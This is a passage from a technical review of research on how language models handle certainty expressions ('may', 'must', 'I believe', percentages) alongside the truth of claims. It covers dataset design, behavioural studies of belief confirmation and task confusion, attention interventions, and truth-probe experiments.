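"Must" is a poor choice for the confident cells because it may weaken a flat statement. In *The Human and the Mechanical*, Giannakidou and Mari (2024) rank the speaker's commitment as strongest in "It is raining", weaker in "It must be raining" and weakest in "It might be raining". On their account, people say "must" when the evidence favours a claim without settling it, so the word sounds odd from someone watching the rain through a window. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) instead treats "must" as an expression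 of certainty.

"Must" can also express obligation, and it does so more often. According to corpus figures in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), only 16% of uses of "must" in mostly written American English concern what the speaker knows or infers, compared with 83% for "may". "Might" is even safer, since *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) notes that it arguably has no other sense.

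"May" can also express a settled fact. *The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable* (Pyatkin, Sadde et al., 2021) contrasts a sentence saying that symptoms may include fever, which is general medical knowledge, with one saying that a particular patient may have a condition, which is a guess. Claims about a single place or event, such as "Paris is in France", avoid this ambiguity because they can't be true only some of the time.

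Contrasting "I know" with "I believe" would change both the expressed certainty and how models treat the claim. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) reports that models readily rejected false statements in direct fact-checking but rejected similar statements less readily when they followed "I know that". When a false claim followed "I believe that", models often corrected it instead of accepting that the speaker believed it.

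A sentence that attributes a belief to someone can express two levels of certainty, the believer's and the writer's. *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017) notes that "Peter affirmed" a claim presents it as certain for Peter and leaves the writer uncommitted. *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection* (2022) handles this by assigning each label to a source-event pair. Because they mix the two levels, attributed sentences are poorly suited to finding a certainty direction, but they are useful for testing one. If "Maria is sure that" moves the activations as far along the direction as "It is certain that", the direction probably tracks words about certainty rather than the writer's commitment.

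### Truth of the sentence and truth of the claim

Someone who knows no geography could say "It may be that Paris is in Japan" without making a mistake, even though the sentence contains a false claim. On Giannakidou and Mari's account, "may" leaves open whether the claim is true. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of researchers who say they are likely to present a paper at a conference. The conference proceedings would show whether they presented it, but not whether it had been likely. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore separate *factuality*, whether an event happened, from *modality*, the perspective from which a sentence describes it, and call the two orthogonal.

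Labelling whole sentences instead of claims would undo the crossing. Suppose annotators accept every "may" sentence because it leaves both possibilities open, and judge the "certain" sentences by their claims. Three of the four combinations of wording and truth then count as true, and only confident false sentences count as false. With the signs c for certainty and t for truth, the label is

s = ½(1 − c + t + ct).

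Certainty and truth have equal weight in this label, and the minus sign means that hedging makes a sentence count as true. A probe that detected only hedging would reach an AUROC of 0.83 on these labels. Other annotators might reject "It may be that Paris is in Japan" because they know where Paris is, so the labels would also depend on who assigned them.

Existing factuality corpora use "factuality" to mean how a text presents an event, so a researcher would still have to label whether each claim is true. FactBank, a collection of annotated news articles, combines three levels of certainty (certain, probable and possible) with positive or negative polarity, as *Neural models of factuality* (2018) explains. *MAVEN-Fact* (2024) uses similar labels, under which "It is certain that Paris is in Japan" would count as certain and positive, even though it is false.

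Annotation conventions also vary. The instructions in *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) put "might" under "probably true", while the nearest label in *MAVEN-Fact* is "possible". *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) compares seven datasets and finds that annotators for two of them rated embedded claims with any modal verbs and negations left in, whereas FactBank's annotators rated them with these removed. For a crossed dataset, the simplest rule is to write each claim as its own sentence, without modals or negation, label it once, and copy the label to every wording.

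### Phrases that reverse the claim

Someone who says "I doubt that Paris is in Japan" thinks the claim is probably false, even though the phrase sounds like a hedge. Changing "It is certain that" to "I doubt that" therefore lowers the certainty and also reverses the polarity.

Let the polarity q be +1 for phrases that present the claim as true or possibly true, and −1 for phrases that lean against it. If all the confident sentences begin "It is certain that" and all the hedged ones begin "I doubt that", q equals c in every sentence. The difference in means is then 2(C + Q), where Q is the effect of polarity. A speaker leans the right way when qt is +1. Because qt equals ct in this dataset, an apparent interaction between certainty and truth could instead be an effect of whether the speaker leans the right way.

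"I am 0% certain that Paris is in Japan" can mean that the speaker has no confidence in the claim or that the speaker rules it out. On the second reading, the speaker is as sure as someone who says "100%", but sure that the claim is false. A scale from 0% to 100% therefore mixes polarity (whether the speaker accepts or rejects the claim) with certainty, which is lowest near 50%.

Ji and colleagues define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener assigns to the claim. This definition has the same problem if the claim stays fixed. Suppose a listener gives "Paris is in Japan" a probability of 0.5 after "maybe", 0.2 after "I doubt that" and 0 after a flat denial. The uncertainty scores are then 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so the flat denial counts as the most uncertain even though it is the firmest. Measuring certainty as distance from 0.5 puts the three in the right order, at 0, 0.3 and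 0.5.

A researcher can either exclude phrases that reverse the claim or cross negation with certainty. Crossing them requires pairing both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan" with each of "It is certain that" and "It may be that". The negation has to stay inside the claim, because "It is not certain that Paris is in Japan" is a hedge, while "It is certain that Paris is not in Japan" is a confident denial. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists alternative wordings that keep these meanings distinct, such as "There's a chance" for "might".

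### Measuring how strong a phrase is

Surveys give a starting point for assigning probabilities to certainty phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) assigns numbers to hedges using a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which averaged people's readings of 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". However, the averages don't show the range of probabilities for which one person may use a phrase, or how differently other people may understand it.

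Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each phrase as a probability distribution and fit these distributions to a survey of radiologists. They suggest that "maybe" could be Beta(2,2), a symmetrical hump with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Suppose "probably" is Beta(4,2), with a mean of 0.67. If we draw a value at random from each distribution, the value for "maybe" will be higher 29% of the time. If we instead compare "maybe" with "almost certainly", and take the latter to be Beta(18,2), with a mean of 0.9, the value for "maybe" will be higher only 4% of the time. A dataset with two levels of certainty should therefore use phrases that are far apart on the scale.

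Models may not interpret the phrases as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to give numbers for 11 probability expressions and compared the answers with human norms. The numbers for "possible" varied most. When converting words to numbers and back, most models were consistent, but a few did no better than chance. Researchers should run this kind of check on the model whose activations they plan to study.

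The phrases a model chooses for its own answers are a less reliable guide. Liu and Cohan used each phrase's average internal confidence on one set of questions to predict the confidence of other sentences containing the phrase. The average error was 0.08–0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12–0.29 on other datasets. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Telling the model that it had good access to its own uncertainty brought the averages for different phrases closer together in all four models they tested.

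Counting keywords is worse, because it ignores how words combine. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, used a word list to find 547 "high-certainty" sentences in interviews with the investor Ray Dalio. A language model reading the whole sentences classified 135 of them as hedged and 88 as neutral. One contained the phrase "never absolutely totally confident", which scored as certain because of "never" and "absolutely". Another mentioned "a certain body", where "certain" means "particular". No person labelled the sentences, so the 41% disagreement isn't quite an error rate. Chen compared the model with a second one, but only on average correlations, not sentence by sentence. Still, the examples show why sorting natural text by keyword is a risky way to fill the cells.

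Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested automatic measures of certainty on edited versions of 400 scientific findings. Two language models made minimal edits that kept, lowered or raised the certainty. Small classifiers trained on human ratings detected the decreases but mostly missed the increases. One classifier scored a finding at 0.997 when it used "suggested" and at 0.999 after the edit changed this to "strongly support". The first score was already so high that it could barely rise. Asking GPT-5.4-nano for a score between 0 and 1 also failed, with a median change of about zero.

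Direct comparison worked much better. When GPT-5.4-mini was given both versions and reasoned about them before choosing the more certain one, it was right for 99 of 100 decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. It did less well on pairs meant to be equally certain, labelling only 62 of 100 as ties. For another 25, its answers for the two text orders didn't match.

People also find near-ties hard to judge. Three of the paper's authors agreed fairly well on the raised and lowered pairs (a kappa of about 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the equal ones (0.22). In a larger study with 129 participants, agreement was only about 0.25. The model still matched the average judgment better than a typical participant did. Comparisons can therefore confirm that a confident phrase is stronger than a hedged one, but they are much weaker evidence that two phrases are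 equally strong.

### Controls for each item

Each certainty level should have several phrases. With only one confident phrase and one hedged phrase, the certainty direction includes every difference between the two. Suppose each phrase has its own effect on the activations, with a standard deviation of s along some direction. With k phrases per level, these effects leave an error of s√(2/k) in the difference in means, which is 1.41s for one phrase, s for two and 0.71s for four. Adding more claims to the dataset doesn't reduce this error. Some phrases, preferably ones with a different grammatical form, should also stay out of training so that a probe can't succeed by recognising words it has already seen.

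Certainty phrases differ in length, which changes where the claim starts. "Perhaps" is one word and "I am 95% certain that" is five. Phrases that share a frame, such as "It is ___ that", start the claim at the same word and keep the speaker and polarity constant. Their token counts can still differ because a model's tokenizer may split a rare word into pieces, so the researcher has to count tokens with that tokenizer.

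Poulis and colleagues found that a preceding question can rotate the truth direction, which suggests comparing certainty phrases with a neutral filler. "On another point, Paris is in France" adds three words and a comma to a flat statement without obviously making it firmer or weaker. "The claim is that" would be less neutral, since it reports the claim without endorsing it. Giannakidou and Mari rank flat assertion highest for commitment, so a direction for the writer's commitment should place the filler sentences with the confident ones, whereas a direction for certainty words would place them between the confident and hedged ones.

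*The same claim in every wording.* Subtracting the activation for "It is possible that Paris is in France" from the activation for "It is certain that Paris is in France" removes whatever the claim contributes equally to both, but not effects that depend on how the phrase and the claim fit together. "It is possible that Paris is in France" sounds odd because nearly everyone knows where Paris is, and an unfamiliar claim wouldn't sound odd in the same way. This difference in oddness could be mistaken for an interaction between certainty and familiarity. Recording the probability the model gives each sentence would help to detect the problem.

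Using a script to write the wordings avoids a problem with language model paraphrases, which can change how certain a statement sounds. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase scientific findings, and between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty. Instructions that included preserving certainty reduced the average from 50.6% to 40.1%. The shifts didn't correlate meaningfully with whether a model agreed with the finding, so they probably wouldn't confound certainty with the model's beliefs, but they would still put sentences in the wrong cells of the dataset.

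All wordings of a claim must be in the same set when the researcher splits the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, a truth probe can memorise that "Paris is in France" is true after one certainty phrase and appear to generalise when it is tested on the same claim after another.

### A small item set

The Paris and Olympic sentences used so far would make a poor dataset because the familiar and unfamiliar claims differ in subject, length and tense. The claims below are all about Olympic sprints. As before, the model's training text ends in December 2023.

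| | Familiar: 2020 Olympics | Unfamiliar: 2024 Olympics |
|---|---|---|
| True | Marcell Jacobs won the men's 100 metres. | Noah Lyles won the men's 100 metres. |
| True | Andre De Grasse won the men's 200 metres. | Letsile Tebogo won the men's 200 metres. |
| False | Marcell Jacobs won the men's 200 metres. | Noah Lyles won the men's 200 metres. |
| False | Andre De Grasse won the men's 100 metres. | Letsile Tebogo won the men's 100 metres. |

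In the full sentences, each claim ends with "at the 2020 Olympics" or "at the 2024 Olympics". Every athlete and every distance appears equally often in true and false claims, so neither predicts the truth label. Lyles won both distances at the 2023 World Championships, so a model could reasonably predict either claim about him. The researcher also has to confirm that the model can recall the 2020 results, for example by having it complete the sentences.

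| Use | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It is certain that Noah Lyles won … | It is possible that Noah Lyles won … |
| Training | It is clear that Noah Lyles won … | It is plausible that Noah Lyles won … |
| Held out | Noah Lyles certainly won … | Noah Lyles possibly won … |

Eight claims with four training phrases make 32 sentences, four in each cell. The adverbs add 16, and the flat and filler versions add eight each, for 64 in total. The second pair of training phrases keeps the dataset from depending on "possible", which models interpret variably. "Clear" and "plausible" both hint at evidence, so that side effect is present at both levels of certainty. Before using the phrases, the researcher should have people compare the confident and hedged versions of the same claim, in varied order.

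The year still identifies which claims are unfamiliar, so a familiarity direction found with this dataset could be a direction for dates. Ruling that out would require claims that are unfamiliar for some other reason. The four claims about one Olympics are also linked, since a model that has learned who won the 100 metres can infer that the other athlete didn't. A usable dataset would repeat the pattern with many other pairs of events and keep each group of four claims together when splitting the data.

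## Behavioural experiments that cross stated certainty with truth

The simplest experiment is to give a model statements like these and record its answers. Most such experiments vary wording and truth but use only claims that are probably familiar to the models. They can reveal an interaction, such as a phrase that changes a model's answers about false claims but not about true ones.

### Certainty phrases in question prompts

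An early example is *Navigating the Grey Area*, in which Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto added the beginning of an answer to a trivia question and let the model finish it. A prompt might read "What is the capital of France? I think it's". They wrote 50 openings and tried each on 53 questions about capital cities and 200 from each of three larger sets. Their main model was davinci, a version of GPT-3.

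Accuracy depended heavily on the opening phrase. On the capitals, GPT-3 got 14% right after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases. On TriviaQA, it got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Across the four question sets, accuracy averaged 47% after hedged phrases and 40% after confident ones. Much of this difference came from verbs such as "realize" and "know", which presuppose that the claim is true, so the difference isn't purely an effect of certainty. Accuracy was 7.6 points higher after hedges than after phrases such as "I'm certain" in davinci, but only 2.9 points higher in the stronger GPT-4. The small model Ada did slightly better after the confident phrases.

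Percentages at the top of the scale had a similar effect. Accuracy usually peaked when the prompt expressed 70% to 90% certainty. In 21 of 28 comparisons, GPT-3 gave the right answer a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%".

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in The Pile. In its Stack Exchange section, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help often wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", which admits ignorance. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%", 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty. A model that learned these patterns might associate confident phrases with people who don't know the answer. This explanation is plausible, but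 the evidence is a correlation, since nobody trained a model on text with the pattern removed.

These prompts vary only the wording. The phrase comes before the answer, so whether the resulting claim is true depends on what the model writes next. The experiment therefore measures how wording affects accuracy, but not whether "I'm certain" affects a model differently before a true claim than before a false one. *SWAY* (2026) has the same limitation. It measures how the commitment in a user's wording changes a model's tendency to agree, but doesn't label the user's claims as true or false. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) varies both wording and truth. It adds confident phrases, hedges or nothing to correct and incorrect answers, which another model then grades.

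### Reading another speaker's certainty

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues fixed the claim in advance and asked about someone else's certainty. A typical sentence begins "Maria believes it is likely that". The reader then gives the probability, from Maria's perspective, that the claim is true, choosing a multiple of 5 from 0 to 100. There were 14 expressions:

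- Six lean towards the claim: "almost certain", "highly likely", "very likely", "likely", "probable" and "somewhat likely".
- Six lean against it: "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely", "not likely", "doubtful", "very unlikely" and "highly unlikely".
- "Possible" and "uncertain" lean neither way.

For a baseline, the researchers wrote 60 statements that readers can't check, such as one saying that Maria's boss has two pets. They collected ratings from 94 people, each of whom saw 28 sentences. They scored every answer by the percentage of baseline answers that matched it. If 20% of the ratings for "likely" were 75, an answer of 75 would score 20. Someone who always gave the most common rating would average 27.6, and individual people averaged 17.6.

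Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the average person. Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 scored 24.4, while the two weakest models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, scored 11.1 and 8.1. The measure favours giving the most common answer every time, so GPT-4's higher score doesn't mean that it understands "likely" better than people do. The middle half of people's ratings for an expression spanned 15 points on average, compared with about 1 point for GPT-4. Still, most of the models clearly interpreted the expressions roughly correctly.

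The main test used 60 verifiable statements, with one true and one false statement written from each of 30 easy trivia questions. For example, "New York is known as the Big Apple" was paired with a false version about the Big Orange. The researchers also asked four of the models directly whether the statements were true. GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly labelled all the true statements and at least 93% of the false ones, so these claims were familiar to them. If Maria calls a statement "likely", a model should give the same number for the true and false versions, because the question is about her belief.

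The six models that had agreed best with people gave answers that averaged 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones. A separate group of 89 people showed a much smaller difference. Agreement with the baseline also fell, by an average of 4.3 points for the models and 0.9 for people.

The shift depended heavily on the expression, so wording and truth interacted. It was 49.5 points for "possible" and around 5.7 for "uncertain". If the average of 7.0 weights the 14 expressions equally, "possible" alone accounts for about half of it, and the other 13 average about 3.7.

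A careful reader might also let the truth of the claim influence the answer. People tend to be more confident in things that are true, so knowing that a claim is true is some evidence about how confident the speaker was, especially if the speaker's phrase was vague. Suppose a phrase has the distribution Beta(a, b), as in the earlier example with "maybe", and that speakers are well calibrated, meaning that claims they consider 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Learning that the claim is true changes the distribution to Beta(a + 1, b), and learning that it is false changes it to Beta(a, b + 1). The two averages differ by

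1/(a + b + 1).

For "maybe", or Beta(2,2), the difference is 20 points, and for "almost certainly", or Beta(18,2), it is less than 5. So it makes sense that a vague word such as "possible" would shift more than a precise one, but 49.5 points is too much. Even if people used "possible" equally often for every probability from 0 to 1, the difference would be only 33 points. A larger difference would require people to use the word mostly when they were nearly sure that the claim was true or nearly sure it was false.

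Each answer was the model's single most probable number, so a small change in its probabilities could have changed the answer a lot. The researchers therefore repeated the test, taking into account the probabilities of the different numbers. The gap between true and false statements was 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT, so the effect doesn't depend on how they extracted the answer.

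They also tested another 400 statements from school science questions, half of them true. Every model except Gemma 2B showed a significant gap, from 5.87 points for OLMo 7B to 17.26 for Llama 3 70B. An appendix describes these gaps as smaller than the original ones, but most of that range is above the original average of 7.0, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

The same bias may affect ordinary writing tasks. Belem, Kelly and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages, each reporting that scientists considered a claim "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main cause of climate change, but it wrote of a "possible link" for the false claim that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. This is only one pair, but changing how certain scientists were in a summary matters more in practice than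 giving a wrong number in a survey.

The statements about pets and similar matters provide a baseline for how models interpret each phrase. Because they have no truth labels, they can't be used to compare true and false claims that are unfamiliar to a model, as the unfamiliar cells of a full grid could.

### Confirming a belief the user has stated

A simpler test is to tell a model "I believe that QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994" and then ask "Do I believe that QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994?" The correct answer is yes, even though QR codes were invented in Japan. This is one of 13 tasks in KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), the dataset that Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced in *Belief in the Machine*. For each of ten subjects, they collected 50 true statements from reference works and changed each slightly to produce a false version. Two of the researchers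 checked the false statements. The resulting 1,000 statements fill the templates for all 13 tasks, which makes 13,000 questions.

The 15 models they tested confirmed 92.1% of the user's true beliefs and 54.4% of the false ones. GPT-4 fell from 93.4% to 22.0%.

KaBLE also has a task in which the model judges whether the claim itself is true. For true claims, accuracy was 92.1% after "I know that" and 83.7% after "I believe that". Models may treat a claim as more likely to be true when the user professes to know it, or they may just answer yes more often after "know". The results for false claims can't distinguish between these explanations, because KaBLE sets no correct answer for a false claim that follows "I know that".

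Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, replaced "believe" in the belief question with other expressions. They tested 18 expressions in all, each with the 500 true and 500 false claims, on ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. The expressions include positive ones such as "think" and "am certain", evidential ones such as "vaguely remember" and "read online", negative ones such as "don't believe" and "seriously doubt", and "am X% confident" with six values of X. The correct answer is always yes, because the question only repeats what the user has just said.

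Truth should therefore make no difference, but average accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones after "vaguely remember", 49 points higher after "am certain" and 28 points higher after "believe". After "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims.

The size of the gap depends on the wording, but not in any simple way on how certain the wording sounds. "Vaguely remember" and "am certain" are near opposite ends of the certainty scale, yet their gaps differ by one point. An experiment using only these two phrases would have shown a large effect of truth and almost no interaction with certainty, whereas one comparing "am certain" with "believe" would have shown an interaction of 21 points.

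The percentages give a cleaner comparison because only the number in the sentence changes. In the five largest models, accuracy was at least 73%, and usually above 90%, for both true and false claims at every level from 0% to 80%. At 100%, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims fell by less than 5 points or not at all.

Nguyen and Salim relate this to the earlier finding that prompts expressing high certainty reduce accuracy. The explanation of that finding based on training text doesn't easily apply here, though. If models misunderstood "100% confident" because people so often write "not 100% sure", they should have had trouble with true claims too. Perhaps "100% confident" sounds more like an assertion that the claim is true, which would lead the model to dispute it when it is false. That could also explain the gap for "am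 certain", but not the one for "vaguely remember".

The averages also hide large differences between models. With "believe", the gap was 3 to 8 points for Gemma 3 27B and 58 to 61 points for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, depending on where "Yes" appeared in the list of options. Size doesn't explain this, because the gap for the slightly smaller Qwen 3.5 27B was only 14 to 16 points.

None of these results establishes that the models respond to truth itself, because neither KaBLE study checked each claim against each model's knowledge. In one example from *Belief in the Machine*, a user told GPT-4o that they believed Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The claim was true, but GPT-4o failed to confirm the belief because its knowledge was out of date. The gap between true and false claims probably reflects a larger gap between claims that agree with what the model learned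 and claims that don't.

### Task confusion

Nguyen and Salim argue that when a model denies that a user holds a belief the user has just stated, it is checking whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. They call this mistake *task confusion*.

Several results in *Belief in the Machine* fit this account. Models confirmed about 80.7% of false beliefs when the believer was James or Mary, compared with 54.4% when it was the user. The claims were equally false, so the difference came from how the models treated the question. Adding a sentence saying that another person did not hold the belief raised accuracy on false claims by 11.7 points, excluding one model that the added sentence confused. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that repeating the word "believe" made the task clearer. Asking "Do I really believe" the claim lowered accuracy on false claims by 9.7 points.

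Nguyen and Salim also had another language model sort 9,000 written responses by their main kind of reasoning. It labelled 42.9% as fact-checking. Those responses confirmed 25.1% of false beliefs, while the others confirmed 75.8%. The labels seem reliable, since the researchers agreed closely with the model on a separate sample that they labelled by hand (a kappa of 0.88 for fact-checking). But the comparison doesn't show that fact-checking caused the lower rate, because something about a prompt could make a model more likely both to check the facts and to answer wrongly.

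To get stronger evidence, they added an instruction to the prompt. In one version, they told the model that its job was "not fact checking" but answering the question about the user's stated belief. The table gives average accuracy for all ten models, in per cent, and each gap is accuracy for true claims minus accuracy for false ones.

| Expression | True claims | False claims | Gap | True, checking forbidden | False, checking forbidden | Gap |
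|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 86.2 | 48.3 | 37.9 | 94.5 | 80.7 | 13.8 |
| vaguely remember | 83.2 | 33.4 | 49.8 | 89.1 | 62.0 | 27.1 |
| am 80% confident | 79.0 | 57.0 | 22.0 | 90.0 | 81.5 | 8.5 |
| seriously doubt | 54.4 | 69.1 | −14.7 | 78.1 | 80.6 | −2.5 |

For the four positive verbs, an instruction that required fact-checking instead lowered accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 37.2% and barely changed accuracy on true ones. Together, the results from the two instructions are good evidence that the models can confirm false beliefs and that fact-checking makes them less likely to do so.

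These results are weaker evidence that fact-checking explains the whole gap. Every instruction also mentioned "the user's stated belief", which makes the task clearer. An instruction that permitted fact-checking still raised accuracy for the positive verbs from 48.3% to 56.8%, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning the user's belief.

Another difficulty is that the correct answer is always yes, so an instruction that made models more agreeable would raise accuracy on both true and false claims, as happened here. For the positive verbs, forbidding fact-checking removed 63% of the errors on false claims and 60% of those on true claims, so the gap narrowed mainly because there were more errors on false claims to begin with. Nguyen and Salim found the same pattern when they moved "Yes" to different positions in the list of options, which rules out a preference for option A but not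 a preference for agreeing. For future work, they suggest questions whose correct answer is no, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would help to test for this preference.

The results for "seriously doubt" say more about which question the models answer by mistake. The answers to three possible questions differ as follows:

| Question the model answers | "I am certain that X", X true | "I am certain that X", X false | "I seriously doubt that X", X true | "I seriously doubt that X", X false |
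|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user hold this view? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is X true? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Is the user right? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The gap reverses after "seriously doubt", with models answering yes more often for false claims, as they would if they sometimes answered whether the user is right. If they only checked whether X is true, they would answer yes more often for true claims after both expressions. Nguyen and Salim likewise describe fact-checking responses in which the model uses the truth of the claim to judge whether the user's belief is correct. The reversal therefore reflects the phrase's polarity rather than low certainty.

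### Suppressing attention to the claim

The instructions change only the network's input. Nguyen and Salim also intervened on the network itself, using *attention*, the mechanism by which each token draws on information from earlier ones. For every token, a model computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.

They first measured what share of the last prompt token's weight went to the claim. Among questions with false claims, this share was higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The difference was significant in nine of the ten models and remained so after correcting for the claim's length. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, for example, the average share was 7.1% for wrong answers and 3.8% for right ones.

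They then reduced this attention while the model wrote its answer. If s is the score that an answer token gives to a token in the claim, the intervention replaces it with

s′ = s + α,

where α is negative. At α = −2, the weight on a claim token falls to about 14% of what it was, relative to the weight on other tokens. They chose the best of four values of α for each model using 50 questions of each type and tested it on the remaining 450.

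In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of false beliefs that the model confirmed from 59% to 71%. A model that had become more agreeable would also have said more often that false claims were true. To check, the researchers asked "Is it true that X?" about the same claims. Accuracy on the false ones fell only from 83% to 80%, so general agreeableness can't explain most of the improvement. The experiment with instructions lacked this control.

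But the intervention worked only in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy changed by about one point or less in eight of the other models, and in Llama 3.2 3B it fell from 40.1% to 37.7%. Some of the larger models already confirmed more than 97% of beliefs and had little room to improve, but Qwen 3.5 4B and 35B-A3B started at 57.7% and 64.7% and still gained nothing. This may be because the intervention blocks only the direct route from the claim to the answer. Other tokens in the prompt can still attend to the claim, and the answer can draw on them. So the failures don't show that the claim's truth is irrelevant in those models. The success in Llama 3.1 8B shows that attention to the claim contributes to that model's errors, but not what the model extracts from the claim or how it represents the user's certainty.

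### What answers leave open about representations

An interaction in a model's answers doesn't require an interaction in its activations. Suppose a model confirms a belief with probability σ(w + 2t), where w depends only on the phrase, t is +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and σ is the logistic function that a linear probe uses. Inside the model, the effects of wording and truth add together. If w is 4, the model confirms 99.8% of true beliefs and 88.1% of false ones. If a different phrase lowers w to 2, these become 98.2% and 50.0%. Accuracy falls by less than 2 points on true claims and by 38 on false ones, which is very similar to the result for "100% confident".

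This model cannot produce a reversal. Because σ always increases, if truth makes a yes more likely after one phrase, it must do so after every phrase. All ten of the language models Nguyen and Salim tested had a positive gap with "believe", so the negative average for "seriously doubt" means that the effect of truth changed direction in at least some of them. Even so, the change could occur when the language model selects which question to answer, long after it has represented the claim and the user's attitude separately.

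Good performance doesn't prove that a model represents certainty and truth separately either. Because "Do I believe that X?" repeats the user's words, a model could answer every KaBLE belief question correctly by detecting the repetition, without representing certainty or truth. The labelled responses suggest that this happens, since 16.8% of them did little more than point out that the question repeated the statement. Matching words is less helpful for reporting a number for Maria's belief, but a model could still learn a typical number for each phrase and not use it for anything else.

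Failure also does not prove that a representation is missing. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tests what models report about one character's view of another character's false belief. Models without instruction tuning failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, giving an object's true colour instead of the colour the character believed it was. Instruction-tuned models passed from about 7 billion parameters. The paper calls this a "display boundary", a limit on what a model shows in a particular format, and cautions that the untuned models may still perform the underlying computation. Nguyen and Salim's instruction is a similar case within a single model. Adding a sentence that forbids fact-checking leaves the weights unchanged, yet the model then confirms many beliefs it would otherwise have denied.

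## Probes on statements worded with more or less certainty

Instead of asking a model questions, researchers can test it more directly by recording its activations while it reads a hedged or confident claim and scoring them with a truth probe. If "Paris is in France" gets the same score after "I'm 70% certain that" as after "I'm 100% certain that", the difference in wording doesn't affect the probe's output for that claim. If the score rises with the percentage for both true and false claims, the probe's direction mixes truth with expressed certainty.

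Searches found only one experiment that applied truth probes to hedged and confident versions of the same claims. It was a Stanford course project from 2024 that has not been peer reviewed. The searches found nothing comparable from 2025 or 2026.

### A truth probe on percentage prefixes

In *An Inside Look Into How LLMs Fail to Express Complete Certainty*, Fajardo investigated why the models in *Navigating the Grey Area* did worse after "100%" than after "90%". Fajardo hypothesized that models treat 100% certainty as if it were 0%.

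Fajardo used 6,084 statements from Azaria and Mitchell, half true and half false, on six topics, including cities, animals and inventions. Fajardo ran each statement through the open model Mistral 7B and recorded the activations at the last token in five layers. The probe was Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA, a small neural network with several layers rather than a linear probe. Fajardo trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn.

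In the main test, the probe was trained on plain statements and then classified statements that began "I'm X% certain that", with X at 0, 70, 90 or 100. Fajardo expected accuracy of at least 60% when X was 70 or 90, and at most 40% when X was 0 or 100. In a second version, the probe was trained on statements with 24 other prefixes, none containing a number. The table gives average accuracy at layer 16, in per cent.

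| Training statements | Plain | 0% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.0 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 54.8 |
| With 24 other prefixes | not tested | 50.6 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 54.9 |

Adding a percentage prefix clearly affected the probe trained on plain statements, but the choice of percentage made little difference. Accuracy was poor with all four percentages, ranging from 51% to 55% across the five layers, and within a layer it varied by at most 1.5 points between them.

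The probe's accuracy was already low on plain statements, so it had little room to fall when the wording changed. At layer 16, which gave the best average, accuracy ranged from 55% on cities to 78% on companies. Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction in a Mistral model, so the poor result for cities may come from the probe or its training rather than from missing information in the network. A probe this weak can't establish how well the model represents truth after a change in wording.

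### The effect of a new sentence form

Fajardo attributes the drop to sentence structure, because the probe was trained only on plain statements. Other studies support this explanation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compares linear probes, non-linear probes and P(True), the probability a model assigns to a statement being true. All three became less accurate as superficial changes made the statements' wording less predictable for the models, even for facts the models could reproduce correctly.

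In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction for honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions worded like those in its training data. On paraphrases, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in five kinds of model. A better cutoff would not have helped, because AUROC does not depend on the choice of cutoff. Replacing single words lowered AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back.

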